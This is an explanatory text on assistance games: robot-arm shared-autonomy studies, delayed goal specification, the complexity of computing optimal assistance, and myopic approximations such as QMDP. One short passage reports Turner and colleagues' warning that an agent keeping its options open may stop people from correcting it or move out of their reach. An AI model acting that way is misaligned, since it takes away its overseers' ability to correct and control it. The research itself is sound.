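Javdani and colleagues used a cost that is constant per step when the arm is far from a target and shrinks in proportion to the distance when it is close. Far from the objects, the arm therefore moves toward all the goals at once, weighting each by its probability. Suppose two equally likely cups stand 30 centimeters ahead of the robot's hand, one 10 centimeters to the left and the other 10 centimeters to the right. The leftward and rightward motions cancel, and the hand moves forward at about 95% of the speed it would have with a known goal. If the hand is exactly between the cups, the motions cancel completely, and the assistant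 does nothing until the human steers toward one of them.

Javdani and colleagues infer the human's goal from the joystick inputs, assuming that a human with goal $g$ chooses inputs with a probability that falls exponentially with their extra cost for that goal. They update the belief only on these inputs, not on the arm's path. Otherwise the assistant would push the arm toward the most likely cup, count that movement as evidence for the cup, and become more confident because of its own action.

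### What the people in the studies did and disliked

The first study had 10 participants, all with experience in robotics. Each used two joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup, once with the POMDP method and once with a predict-then-act method that blends the human's input with automatic movement as confidence rises. The POMDP method was faster (p = 0.006) and needed less joystick input (p = 0.021), but participants felt more in control with blending (p = 0.007). One participant said the POMDP method was a little faster, but "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the POMDP method), the average was 2.9, although with so few people the preference was not statistically significant.

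The joystick records help explain the split. Some of those who liked the POMDP method let the arm do most of the work and pushed only to correct it. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the arm, which was taking a route they would not have chosen. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024) addresses this kind of problem, arguing that while a robot learns what the human wants, its designers also need to make sure the human understands the robot.

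The second study, the one with the fork, used a joystick like those on commercial assistive arms. The joystick controls only two directions at a time, so the user has to keep switching modes. The analysis included 22 of the 23 able-bodied participants, and each used four methods: direct control, blending, the POMDP method, and full autonomy, in which the robot picked a bite itself. The POMDP method took 18.5 seconds on average, less time than blending took to begin helping. It also had a higher success rate than blending (p = 0.0498) and direct control (p = 0.021), and eight people never had to switch modes when using it.

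Here participants ranked the POMDP method above blending (p = 0.006), even though they again felt less in control. They did not rank it significantly above direct control. Full autonomy was fastest, but many people disliked having no choice of food, and one complained that it ignored "the marshmallow I wanted".

When the camera had located a bite slightly wrong, the POMDP method also kept moving the arm back to the wrong spot while the human tried to correct it. The assistant was uncertain which bite the human wanted but treated the bites' positions as known, so it could not interpret the human's push as a correction of the position.

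In the third study, people and a robot called HERB wrapped gifts side by side. The human tied a ribbon around each of four boxes, and the robot had to stamp every box without getting in the way. The robot's goal was any box the human was not working on. The predict-then-act version committed to a box once its prediction of the human's choice reached 50% confidence, and a fixed version stamped the boxes in a random order. The main analysis included 26 of the 28 participants.

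With the POMDP method, the robot's hand never came within 8 centimeters of the human's, while with predict-then-act it was that close 0.44% of the time (p = 0.027). People also stood idle for less time than with the fixed order, 0.46 seconds compared with 1.62. But the task took longer, 65.9 seconds compared with 60.6 for predict-then-act and 58.6 for the fixed order, because the robot's constant replanning slowed its arm. Participants' ratings depended on whether they had experienced a near-collision, but not otherwise on the method.

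Helping early was therefore most useful when the goals shared a difficult first step, as with the fork. On the easier grasping task, people saved time but seem to have minded losing control, and the fixed order was quicker for stamping boxes. The studies also compared particular predict-then-act systems, which waited for a confidence threshold and would have waited less with a better predictor.

### When the human reveals the goal all at once

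Turner and colleagues call problems like that of the restaurant, which prepares before its customers order, *delayed-specification assistance games*. Their result for a constant chance of hearing the goal at each step, given earlier, is a special case of a formula that holds for any distribution of the time $t$ at which the human speaks. Until then, the best policy $\pi$ maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^i \bar R(s_i) + \gamma^t\, \bar V^{*}(s_t)\right].$$

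As in the earlier result, $\bar R(s)$ is the reward of state $s$ averaged over goals, and $\bar V^{*}(s)$ is the average over goals of the best total reward from $s$ once the assistant knows the goal.

An assistant that fits a reward function to what it has heard so far, and then optimizes it, maximizes only the average reward $\bar R$. If coffee is slightly more likely than tea, it may make coffee. The delayed-specification assistant also counts the value of a full kettle and two clean cups, which let it make either drink once the human chooses. How much this matters depends on how long the human takes to speak. Maximizing $\bar R$ is optimal if the human will never speak. When every state has the same average reward, the assistant should keep as many useful options open as it can.

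The timing of the announcement also determines how complicated the policy has to be. A restaurant that knows its customers order at noon should behave differently at 11:55 than at 9:00. If the announcement instead has a constant chance $p$ of arriving at each step, the expected remaining wait never changes, so the policy doesn't need to track the time. Turner and colleagues suggest $p = 1/t_{\text{avg}}$ for a designer who knows only the average wait $t_{\text{avg}}$, because this adds the fewest assumptions about the timing.

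Turner and colleagues used the model to study side effects, meaning damage that an AI does because its designer forgot to forbid it. In two small grid environments, they compared an agent that optimizes its stated reward with one that also pays a penalty for changing its ability to pursue 20 randomly generated rewards. In one grid the agent can get a crate permanently stuck in a corner, and in the other it can bump into a moving person. The designer reveals the true reward at step 10 of 20. For 1,000 random true rewards, the penalized agent scored higher 78% of the time in the crate grid but only 49% of the time in the other, and they do not know why the results differ. Neither agent computes the optimal policy for the delayed game. The experiment supports using the formula to grade cautious behavior, but it does not test an assistant that plans with the formula.

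The model also assumes that the assistant's actions do not affect when the announcement comes. Turner and colleagues warn that in a shared environment, an agent that seeks to keep its options open may prevent people from correcting it, or may move out of their reach.

### What the advantage depends on

The argument that an unrestricted assistant earns at least as much expected reward as a learn-first one assumes that the person behaves according to the human model. The unrestricted assistant can do worse with a real person whose behavior differs from the model.

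A learn-first system needs a human model too, to interpret answers. But how people answer "tea or coffee?" is easier to model correctly than how they walk around a kitchen, and the unrestricted assistant relies on models of both. It may also rely on a prediction of when the human will come back. Another advantage of learning first is that it produces a reward function that someone can, at least in principle, examine before anything acts on it.

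*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) tests assistants on simulated humans who are still learning which of several options they like. An assistant trained with the correct model of this learning helped all four kinds of imperfect learner. An assistant that wrongly assumed the human already chose well, apart from occasional random errors, could leave the human worse off than having no assistant.

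In the studies by Javdani and colleagues, the human model was also wrong. It assumed that people steer as if the robot were not helping, but some participants changed their strategy and let the arm do most of the work. The method still saved these people time. One likely reason is that Javdani and colleagues used the model only to infer the goal. They planned the robot's movements as if the human would stop steering and the robot would finish alone, partly because this approach is less sensitive to errors in the model.

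*AvE* (2020) proposes an assistant that increases the human's *empowerment*, their ability to control their surroundings, instead of inferring their goal, which is hard when there are many candidates or no one can list them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to multiple time steps and warns that slightly wrong reward functions can lead to directly harmful assistance. An empowering assistant would fill the kettle and clear the counter whatever the human wanted. Unlike an assistant that solves the assistance POMDP, it has no reason to make the coffee once it is obvious that the human wants coffee.

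The unrestricted assistant also has a harder planning problem. After a learn-first system has fitted its reward, it only has to solve an ordinary MDP, which computers can do efficiently. The assistance POMDP requires planning over beliefs, which is intractable in general. Javdani and colleagues needed a new movement 50 times a second, and they achieved this with hindsight optimization, which never takes an action in order to learn something. An assistant that uses it can still make the dough early and learn from ordinary movements, but it would never choose to ask about the compost.

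## How hard is it to compute the best assistance for a known human policy?

The tea-and-coffee POMDP was small enough to solve by hand. The difficulty of larger tasks depends on how quickly the work grows as a designer adds rooms, goals and steps. Computer scientists sort problems into classes by this growth. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and the *NP-complete* problems are the hardest in NP. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and the *PSPACE-complete* problems are the hardest in PSPACE.

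Solving very large sudokus is a typical NP-complete problem. A filled-in grid is easy to check, even if it was hard to find. PSPACE-complete problems are more like finding a winning plan in a board game. The plan needs a reply to everything the opponent might do, so it can be too long to write down, let alone check. Nobody has proved that P, NP and PSPACE differ, but most computer scientists believe they do, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problem.

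### The question and its limits

Complexity classes apply to yes-or-no questions, so Fern and colleagues rephrase the search for the best assistant as a yes-or-no question. Given an HGMDP, a number of steps $m$ and a reward target $r^*$, is there an assistant policy with an expected total reward of at least $r^*$ within $m$ steps? The assistant knows the human's policy and may use the whole history of states and actions.

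The number of steps may grow only in proportion to the length of the HGMDP's description. This limit matters because for POMDPs in general, with discounted rewards and no final step, the question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, in their survey of known results on the difficulty of POMDPs.

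An assistant that knows the goal faces an ordinary MDP, and the question is in P. With a hidden goal, the question is still in PSPACE, because an HGMDP is a POMDP and the short-horizon question for POMDPs is in PSPACE. Fern and Tadepalli proved in 2010 that the question is PSPACE-complete for HGMDPs, even if every action in the world has a deterministic outcome. This is true even though an HGMDP looks much simpler than a general POMDP, since only the goal is hidden, it never changes, and every human action is potential evidence about it.

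### Turning a logic puzzle into an assistance problem

The proof shows that anyone who could solve HGMDPs quickly could also quickly solve a logic problem that is already known to be PSPACE-complete. The problem has a list of true-or-false variables, alternating between "for all" and "there exists", and a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$". It can be seen as a game in which an opponent sets the "for all" variables and a player sets the "there exists" variables, taking turns in the order of the list. The problem is to decide whether the player can make every clause true however the opponent plays.

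Fern and Tadepalli turn any such game into an HGMDP:

1. Each clause becomes a possible goal. The human picks one at random, with equal probabilities, and the assistant cannot see which.
2. The world state records which variable comes next and whether the human's clause is already true.
3. The assistant sets the "there exists" variables. The human sets the "for all" variables by flipping a coin, whatever the goal is.
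4. When every variable has a value, the reward is 1 if the human's clause is true and 0 if it is not.

The question is then whether the assistant can reach an expected reward of 1. Since 1 is the maximum, it can do so only by succeeding for every clause and every sequence of coin flips, which is the same as always winning the game.

Suppose there are two variables and two clauses, "$x$ or $y$" and "not $x$ or not $y$", and the human sets $x$ by flipping a fair coin. If the human goes first, the assistant sees the value of $x$ and gives $y$ the opposite value. Both clauses are then true, so the expected reward is 1. If the assistant has to go first and makes $y$ false, the second clause is true, but the first is true only if the coin makes $x$ true. The expected reward is then $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 0.75$. Making $y$ true gives the same value.

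The assistant can see whether the human's clause is already true, but this doesn't help it choose. Once the clause is true, the reward is certain and later choices make no difference. Until then, the assistant has seen the same thing under every clause that is still false, so its next choice cannot depend on which of them is the human's.

The construction also relies on the world's transitions depending on the goal. Setting $x$ to true changes the recorded state if the human's clause contains $x$, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The proof does not settle how hard the problem is when transitions cannot depend on the goal.

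### Where the difficulty comes from

The result is surprising because POMDPs with deterministic actions and observations are easier than general ones. Michael Littman showed in his 1996 thesis that the short-horizon question for them is only NP-complete. *Deterministic POMDPs Revisited* (Bonet, 2009) explains that they are easier because the only uncertainty is about the starting state. Each observation divides the remaining possibilities into groups, and a possibility never splits in two because every action has a certain outcome.

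One of Bonet's examples is the code-breaking game Mastermind, which has 1,296 possible codes with four pegs and six colors. A strategy therefore never has to distinguish more than 1,296 situations at any turn, however many guesses the game allows. This makes a strategy for a short game small enough to write down and check, so the problem is in NP.

In an HGMDP with deterministic dynamics, the kettle and the cupboards behave predictably, but the human's coin flips are still random events in the POMDP. After 30 flips there are more than a billion possible histories, and the assistant's policy may need a different response to each one. Fern and colleagues conclude that any POMDP can be encoded as an HGMDP with deterministic dynamics, because the human's policy can supply all the randomness. If the human's policy is also deterministic, the assistance POMDP is deterministic and the question is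 in NP.

The drop in difficulty depends on the short horizon. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes another result by Littman: when policies may run forever and rewards are never negative, deciding whether any policy for a POMDP earns more than zero is PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE), even if all transitions are deterministic.

Scoring the assistant differently does not make the problem easier either. An HGMDP is in effect a collection of MDPs, one per goal. Bovy and colleagues study similar collections but score a policy by its result in the worst MDP instead of the average, which a designer might prefer if the assistant must not serve any goal badly. The short-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete here too. If the policy may use only the current state and the time, and so cannot learn from the history, the problem is still NP-hard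 and belongs to a class between NP and PSPACE.

### What the proof leaves open

Fern and colleagues call the HGMDPs in their proof "quite pathological". The human's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until the end of the episode, when it is too late to help. A real person who wants coffee does not choose every action at random. Fern and Tadepalli attribute the difficulty to the human being unconstrained, and so able to behave randomly or even work against the assistant.

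Informative behavior does not by itself make the exact question easier. Suppose the human in the proof also announces the goal with probability one half at every turn. There is still a small chance that they never announce it, so an assistant can expect a reward of exactly 1 only if it has a perfect plan for that case. Deciding whether such a plan exists is as hard as before. Bovy and colleagues use this argument to prove that POMDPs remain PSPACE-hard even when each state has a positive probability of being revealed.

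These proofs depend on setting the target expected reward at exactly 1. If the logic formula is false, the assistant may fail for only one clause and one sequence of coin flips. With 50 clauses and 20 flips, its best expected reward could then be as high as $1 - 1/(50 \times 2^{20})$, which is about one part in 52 million below the target. The proofs show that it is hard to tell whether the best expected reward is exactly 1 or slightly less, but not that it is hard to find a nearly optimal policy, which is what a designer usually wants.

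The worst-case results also don't rule out solving small problems exactly. Fern and colleagues point out that the designers of the handwashing assistant for people with dementia could do this because their POMDP had only 1,280 states. The folder-recommendation problem has about 200 million states, and the assistant would have to solve it again after every update to its model of the user.

### Restricting how help works

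The alternative to accepting a hard problem is to look for a realistic restriction that makes it easier. Fern and Tadepalli's *helper-action MDP* (HAMDP) rules out three features of HGMDPs that cause trouble:

- The human may behave so badly without help that their actions say little about the goal. In a HAMDP, the human is competent alone.
- The human may ignore help that would benefit them. In a HAMDP, they always notice and use it.
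- The assistant may make things worse. In a HAMDP, unwanted help costs nothing.

Each human action $a_i$ has a matching helper action $h_i$. In state $s$ with goal $g$, the human considers a set $\Pi(s, g)$ of actions acceptable. If the assistant has just taken $h_i$ and $a_i$ is in this set, the human takes $a_i$ and the reward is 1. Otherwise, the human picks an action as if the assistant had done nothing. There are no other rewards, because the model assumes that the human's acceptable actions already take the costs and benefits of the task into account.

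An assistant that knew the goal could offer acceptable help at every step and earn a reward of $m$ over $m$ steps. The regret of an assistant that does not know the goal is therefore the number of times the human rejects its help.

The doorman game fits this description because opening the wrong door does not lengthen the human's walk. Folder shortcuts also fit, and Fern and Tadepalli add autocomplete and Microsoft's Paperclip. Fetching the coffee jar for a tea drinker does not fit if the human then has to put it back. Asking a question does not fit either, because it is not a step the human would otherwise have taken.

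Solving a HAMDP is still PSPACE-complete in general. The proof reuses the logic game, but the environment, not the human, flips the coins. The human accepts the assistant's suggested value for every variable before the last, and accepts the last value only if their clause is true. The reward target is the number of variables that the assistant sets, so the assistant again has to succeed every time.

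The environment must be random here, unlike in the HGMDP proof. Fern and Tadepalli show that minimizing the worst-case regret is NP-complete when the environment is deterministic and at most $k$ actions are acceptable for each state and goal. In the doorman game, $k$ is 2 because at most two first steps lie on a shortest route to any destination.

The problem is in NP because a good policy is short enough to write down. A policy can be written as a tree of possible events. For any one goal, the tree continues along a single branch when the human accepts the help and splits into at most $k$ branches when they turn it down. A simple rule guarantees that the human turns down help at most $\log_2 |G|$ times, where $|G|$ is the number of goals, and the best policy does at least as well. Each goal therefore reaches at most $k^{\log_2 |G|} = |G|^{\log_2 k}$ endpoints. With 16 goals and $k = 2$,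 that is at most 16 endpoints per goal and 256 in all.

The problem is NP-hard because the logic game is hard even when the assistant sets every variable. The assistant then has to find values that make all the clauses true at once, which is the NP-complete satisfiability problem. Minimizing the *expected* regret is also NP-hard for bounded $k$, and Fern and Tadepalli conjecture that it is in NP.

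### Humans with one acceptable action

A HAMDP is still difficult because help can steer the human. If two routes to the coffee are equally good, the human takes whichever one the assistant makes easier. The assistant's choice therefore affects where the human goes next and what their next step will reveal.

If the human has only one acceptable action for each state and goal, the assistant's choice of help doesn't change what the human does or what the assistant learns. The assistant therefore loses nothing by offering the help that the human is most likely to accept right now, and Fern and Tadepalli prove that this rule maximizes expected reward.

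Minimizing the worst-case regret takes a little more thought, but it is in P if the environment is also deterministic. Each goal then corresponds to a single path, and the paths from one starting point form a tree that branches wherever the goals call for different actions. The lowest worst-case regret that any assistant can achieve equals the *rank* of this tree, which follows from three rules:

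- A leaf has rank 0.
- If two or more children of a node tie for the highest rank, the node's rank is one more than theirs.
- Otherwise, the node has the same rank as its highest-ranked child.

Suppose there are four drinks and the assistant opens doors for the human. In one house, the hall has a left door and a right door. Each leads to a room with two more doors, and each of those four doors leads to a different drink. The layout is a full binary tree with the drinks as its four leaves. Each room has two children of rank 0, so its rank is 1. The hall has two children of rank 1, so its rank is 2. The assistant may guess wrong in the hall and again in the room.

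In another house, the drinks are along a corridor. At the first junction the human turns off for tea or walks on, at the second they turn off for coffee or walk on, and at the third they choose juice or milk. The third junction has two children of rank 0, so its rank is 1. The second has one child of rank 0 (coffee) and one of rank 1 (the third junction), so its rank is also 1. The first junction has rank 1 for the same reason.

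The assistant in the corridor should open the door onward at the first two junctions. If the human turns off the corridor instead, the assistant has made one mistake but now knows the drink. Opening the tea door first would be worse, because the human might walk on and the assistant might then make another mistake. With 1,024 drinks, the corridor would still have rank 1, while a full binary tree would have rank 10.

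At every node, the assistant backs one branch, and in the worst case the human either follows it or takes another branch, which adds 1 to the regret. If one branch has a higher rank than all the others, the assistant should back it, because every other branch has a rank at least 1 lower, which offsets the added regret if the human takes one of them. If two branches tie for the highest rank, the human can take whichever one the assistant did not back, and the regret goes up by 1.

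The tree has at most one path per goal, and a computer can find its rank and the best policy in time proportional to the tree's size. In the original doorman game, where the human sometimes has two acceptable steps, Fern and Tadepalli find that the first choice has a similar effect. Opening a good door first limits the worst-case regret to 1, but opening the door to the right of the starting square raises it to 2.

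The results so far are:

| Assistance problem | Human | Environment | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal known | any fixed policy | random | in P |
| HGMDP, expected reward | random | deterministic | PSPACE-complete |
| HAMDP, expected reward | several acceptable actions | random | PSPACE-complete |
| HAMDP, worst-case regret | at most $k$ acceptable actions | deterministic | NP-complete |
| HAMDP, worst-case regret | one acceptable action | deterministic | in P |

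### Compared with finding the best pair of policies

All of these results take the human's policy as given. The single exchange in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* illustrates how much this simplifies the problem. In it, the human acts on the goal $\theta$, the assistant responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1.

For a fixed human policy $\hat\pi_H$, the assistant can work out its best response to each human action separately:

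$$\pi_R(a^H) \in \arg\max_{a^R} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\, \hat\pi_H(a^H \mid \theta)\, r(a^H, a^R; \theta).$$

With 20 drinks, five possible gestures and 20 possible responses, this takes $20 \times 5 \times 20 = 2{,}000$ terms. There are $5^{20} \times 20^5$, or about $3 \times 10^{20}$, possible pairs of deterministic policies. The human's best policy is easy to find for any given assistant policy, so a designer only needs to search the $20^5 = 3.2$ million assistant policies. But that number grows exponentially with the number of gestures.

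In a small example, the human can make only two gestures, and the assistant responds by bringing one of three trays. Tray A holds tea, coffee, cocoa and milk. Tray B holds tea, coffee and juice, and tray C holds cocoa, milk and water. The human is equally likely to want any of these six drinks, and the reward is 1 if that drink is on the tray.

Suppose the human model uses one gesture for tea, coffee and cocoa and the other for milk, juice and water. The assistant's best policy is to bring tray A for the first gesture and tray C for the second, which gives the human the right drink five times out of six. Under the best pair of policies, the human uses one gesture for tea, coffee and juice and the other for the rest, the assistant brings tray B or tray C, and the human always gets the right drink. To find this pair, a designer has to work out which two trays together hold the most drinks.

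With many trays and gestures, this is the *maximum coverage* problem of choosing $k$ sets that together contain as many elements as possible. Guaranteeing more than a fraction $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the optimum is NP-hard. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* proves that the same limit applies to finding the best pair of policies, even if every reward is 0 or 1 and the human's action is only a signal.

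The paper is mainly about learning over $T$ rounds. The human's preference can change from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed in advance. Regret is how far the players' total reward falls short of 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper gives polynomial-time algorithms that keep regret to roughly $T^{3/4}$, so average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Both the human and the assistant must follow these algorithms. If they agree on a signaling code beforehand, regret falls to roughly $\sqrt{T}$.

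No efficient algorithm can give the same kind of guarantee for a fraction above $1 - 1/e$ unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems solvable in polynomial time by a randomized algorithm that may sometimes miss a "yes" but never wrongly gives one. Most computer scientists expect RP and NP to differ.

For a single exchange, fixing the human's policy turns an NP-hard problem into one that a computer can solve quickly. The lower bound also applies to games with several steps, because a single exchange is a special case of them. The 63% guarantee does not extend to these games, because in the game studied in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, nothing that happens in one round changes the next round's preference or world state. The assistant therefore cannot prepare for later rounds or discover a lasting goal. The paper leaves long interactions under one fixed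 preference to future work.

The simple calculation of the best response does not carry over to several steps either. In a single exchange, the assistant can treat each gesture as a separate problem because nothing happens after its response. Over several steps, its response affects what the human does next and what the assistant can learn from that. The PSPACE result applies to this setting. Finding the best *pair* of policies over several steps also remains slow. Malik and colleagues found a method that takes exponentially less computation than the original reduction to a POMDP, but according to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the remaining planning over beliefs still takes too much computation for an assistant to do while it is helping someone.

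## When does a short-sighted assistant do nearly as well as an optimal one?

Computing the exact best response takes too long for most tasks, so designers often use a *myopic* assistant, which chooses its next action without planning for what later observations will reveal. It still updates its belief as the human acts, but it never acts in order to learn. How much reward this loses depends on the task. For helper-action MDPs (HAMDPs), in which the human takes up useful help and ignores the rest without penalty, Fern and Tadepalli proved in 2010 that a simple myopic rule loses little.

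### A guarantee for harmless help

The rule keeps a list of the goals that are still possible, meaning those for which everything the human has done so far was acceptable. In each state, it looks at every helper action and adds up the prior probabilities of the listed goals for which the human would accept it. It then offers the action with the highest total:

$$\hat\pi(s, H) = \arg\max_{a}\; I_G\big(C(H) \cap G(s, a)\big).$$

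Here $C(H)$ is the list after the history $H$, $G(s,a)$ is the set of goals for which the human would accept action $a$ in state $s$, and $I_G$ gives the total prior probability of a set of goals.

Fern and colleagues call this the *coarsened posterior heuristic* because it uses a cruder version of the assistant's belief. Each goal is either ruled out or keeps its original weight relative to the other remaining goals. The designer therefore needs to know which actions a tea drinker would find acceptable in each state, but not how often they would take each one.

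To see why the rule works, suppose the assistant opens the left door and the human goes through the right one instead. Let $x$ be the total prior probability of the goals on the list that make only the left door acceptable, $y$ the total for those that make only the right door acceptable, and $z$ the total for those that make both acceptable. The assistant preferred the left door, so $x + z \geq y + z$, and therefore $x \geq y$. A human who found both doors acceptable would have used the open one, so only the goals in the $y$ group can remain. Since $y \leq x$, they make up at most half of the prior probability that was on the list.

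Every rejected offer therefore at least halves the total prior probability of the remaining goals. This total starts at 1, so after $n$ rejections it is at most $2^{-n}$. The human's real goal $g$ is always on the list, which means that $I_G(g) \leq 2^{-n}$, or

$$n \leq \log_2 \frac{1}{I_G(g)}.$$

Averaging over the goals gives a bound on the expected number of rejections, which in a HAMDP is the expected regret:

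$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \;\leq\; \sum_g I_G(g) \log_2 \frac{1}{I_G(g)}.$$

The right-hand side is the *entropy* of the goal distribution, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is roughly the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed on average to find out the goal. Fern and Tadepalli find the bound satisfying because a human who wanted to communicate the goal would have to convey about that much information.

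Suppose that half of the people in a house want tea, a quarter want coffee, an eighth want juice and an eighth want milk. The rule misses at most once for a tea drinker, twice for a coffee drinker and three times for the others. The expected number of misses is at most

$$\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac14 \times 2 + \tfrac18 \times 3 + \tfrac18 \times 3 = 1.75.$$

The actual number can be lower. In the corridor from the previous section, the turnings for tea, coffee, and juice or milk come one after another, and the assistant has an even chance of being right at each junction. Everyone reaches the first junction, half of the people reach the second, and a quarter reach the third, so the expected number of misses is $0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875$.

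With eight equally likely goals, the upper bound on expected regret is 3, since $\log_2 8 = 3$. In the worst layout, no assistant can do better than 1.5. This layout is a house in which the human chooses between two doors three times, and each choice splits the remaining goals in half. Whatever the assistant has learned, its next guess has a one in two chance of being right. In general, Fern and colleagues show that in some HAMDPs every assistant has an expected regret of at least $\tfrac12 \log_2 |G|$, where $|G|$ is the number of goals. They leave open how to close the factor-of-two gap between the upper and lower bounds.

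The bound does not depend on the length of the task. In a task of 100 steps with eight equally likely goals, an assistant that knew the goal would have all 100 offers accepted, and one that follows the rule would have at least 97 accepted on average. With a million equally likely goals, it would still average at least 80. The guarantee is much less useful for short tasks. With 226 equally likely folders, for example, it allows up to seven rejected offers, and most people reach a folder in fewer than seven steps.

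### Wrong priors and short-sighted choices

The assistant may not know how common each goal is. If it uses a prior $I'_G$ when the true distribution is $I_G$, the bound on expected regret rises to

$$\sum_g I_G(g) \log_2 \frac{1}{I'_G(g)},$$

which is the entropy plus the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of $I'_G$ from $I_G$, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

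In the house with four drinks, an assistant that treats the drinks as equally likely has a bound of 2 instead of 1.75. An assistant that has the order backwards, giving tea and coffee 1/8 each, juice 1/4 and milk 1/2, has a worse bound of 2.625. If the prior gives probability zero to a drink that someone wants, the bound is infinite.

Equal priors also ensure that no human rejects more than $\log_2 |G|$ offers. In the example, this limit is two for everyone, down from three for the milk drinker and up from one for the tea drinker. No other rule can improve on this limit in general, as the full binary tree of doors showed.

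The rule can still do worse than an assistant that plans ahead. Suppose 45% of people want coffee, 45% want cocoa and 10% want tea. The front door of the house leads to a hall with a separate door for each drink. The side door leads to a passage with a single door, which opens onto a pantry with coffee and cocoa but no tea. Everyone finds the front door acceptable, and coffee and cocoa drinkers like the side door just as much.

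The short-sighted rule opens the front door, since everyone will accept it. In the hall it must choose among three doors, and it is wrong 55% of the time. A better assistant opens the side door first. The 90% who want coffee or cocoa go through it and on to the pantry. Anyone who turns down the side door must want tea, so the assistant can open the correct door in the hall. It makes 0.1 mistakes on average instead of 0.55, because its first choice makes the later guesses easy.

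The side door helps only because some people have two acceptable routes. The rule is exactly optimal for the humans described earlier who have only one acceptable action for each state and goal, because no offer can change where they go.

The proof assumes that the human never makes a mistake. If a tea drinker absent-mindedly opens the coffee door, the rule permanently removes tea from the list of possible goals. The guarantee also does not cover tasks where the assistant's help can do harm. For tasks like these, Fern and colleagues use the full belief over goals, in which a single surprising action lowers a goal's probability without setting it to zero. They combine it with other myopic rules that have no comparable guarantee.

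### Averaging over the goals

The best known of these rules is QMDP, an approximation that Javdani and colleagues used to steer a robot arm and credit to Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling's *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (1995). In the kitchen, as with the robot arm, the designer computes $Q_g$, the value of each action to an assistant that knows the goal is $g$. The assistant then takes the action with the highest average $Q_g$ under its belief about the goal.

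The heavy computation happens before the assistant meets the human, and after that each decision requires only a weighted sum. If the assistant keeps revising its model of the human, the values $Q_g$ change too, but Fern and colleagues point out that standard methods can update them without solving every MDP from scratch.

This average is correct if the assistant will know the goal after its next action. Otherwise it is too high, because it assumes the assistant will know the goal, and knowing the goal never makes the assistant worse off. The overestimate is largest for actions that leave the goal uncertain.

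In the earlier tea-and-coffee example, preparing the right drink earns +1, preparing the wrong one earns −1, asking earns −0.3 and waiting earns −0.1. An assistant that knew which drink the person wanted could earn 1 by preparing it. QMDP therefore values waiting at $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$ and asking at $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$, whatever the assistant's belief.

| Belief in the likelier drink | Prepare it | Ask | Wait | QMDP's choice | Optimal choice |
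|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | wait | ask |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | wait | wait |
| 0.941 | 0.882 | 0.7 | 0.9 | wait | prepare |
| 0.985 | 0.969 | 0.7 | 0.9 | prepare | prepare |

Starting from a belief of 0.5, the QMDP assistant watches until the human has taken three more steps towards one cupboard than towards the other, which takes 4.85 steps on average. It then prepares the right drink 98.5% of the time, and its expected reward is $0.969 - 0.485 = 0.485$. The optimal assistant asks immediately and gets 0.7, so the short-sighted one gets about 30% less.

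QMDP never selects the question here, however uncertain the assistant is, because it treats asking as waiting with a larger penalty. It would select the question only if asking had a smaller penalty than waiting. QMDP also doesn't account for how much the assistant can expect to learn by waiting. If the human chose cupboards at random, the belief would stay at 0.5, the value of waiting would stay at 0.9, and the assistant would wait forever.

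QMDP does much better when the human's actions are more revealing. Suppose each step goes to the right cupboard 96% of the time. The QMDP assistant waits once, its belief rises to 0.96, and preparing the drink is then worth 0.92, more than waiting. The optimal assistant does the same. In this kitchen, QMDP is optimal whenever the human's steps are more than 95% reliable.

Fern and colleagues assume this kind of human when they defend myopic rules. People who pursue a goal tend to reveal it quickly, even if the assistant does nothing, so the assistant seldom needs to act just to learn the goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) cites work in other domains where QMDP performed about as well as methods that plan to gather information. Javdani and colleagues add that an assistant using QMDP will not push against the user just to learn from the reaction.

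*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes the assumption of certainty after one step as optimistic and "rarely tight for typical POMDPs", but identifies games in which it is exactly right. In these games, the human has a different best action for every goal and gives up no reward by choosing it, so a single action reveals the goal. The human also considers how the assistant will interpret each action, unlike the human in the kitchen model, whose steps are independent and slightly noisy.

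### Looking further ahead

A second myopic rule, *policy rollout*, assumes instead that the human will finish the task alone after the assistant's next action. To value an action, the assistant simulates the human finishing from there several times for each goal, then averages the results over the simulations and over its belief about the goal. The assistant doesn't need to solve its MDP for each goal, which helps when those MDPs are too large to solve.

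QMDP assumes perfect help from the next step onwards, while rollout assumes no further help, so the two rules can lead the assistant to commit at different times. Suppose fetching the right jar saves the human one action, fetching the wrong jar adds one, and the assistant could fetch a jar equally well on its next turn. Let $p$ be the probability the assistant assigns to the human wanting coffee. Under rollout, fetching the coffee jar is worth $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ and waiting is worth 0, so the assistant fetches the jar once $p$ is above one half. Under QMDP, waiting is worth 1, because the assistant is assumed to know the right jar next turn. Fetching the coffee jar now is worth only $p$, because a wrong guess adds an action that offsets the one saved by fetching the right jar later, so the assistant waits unless it is certain.

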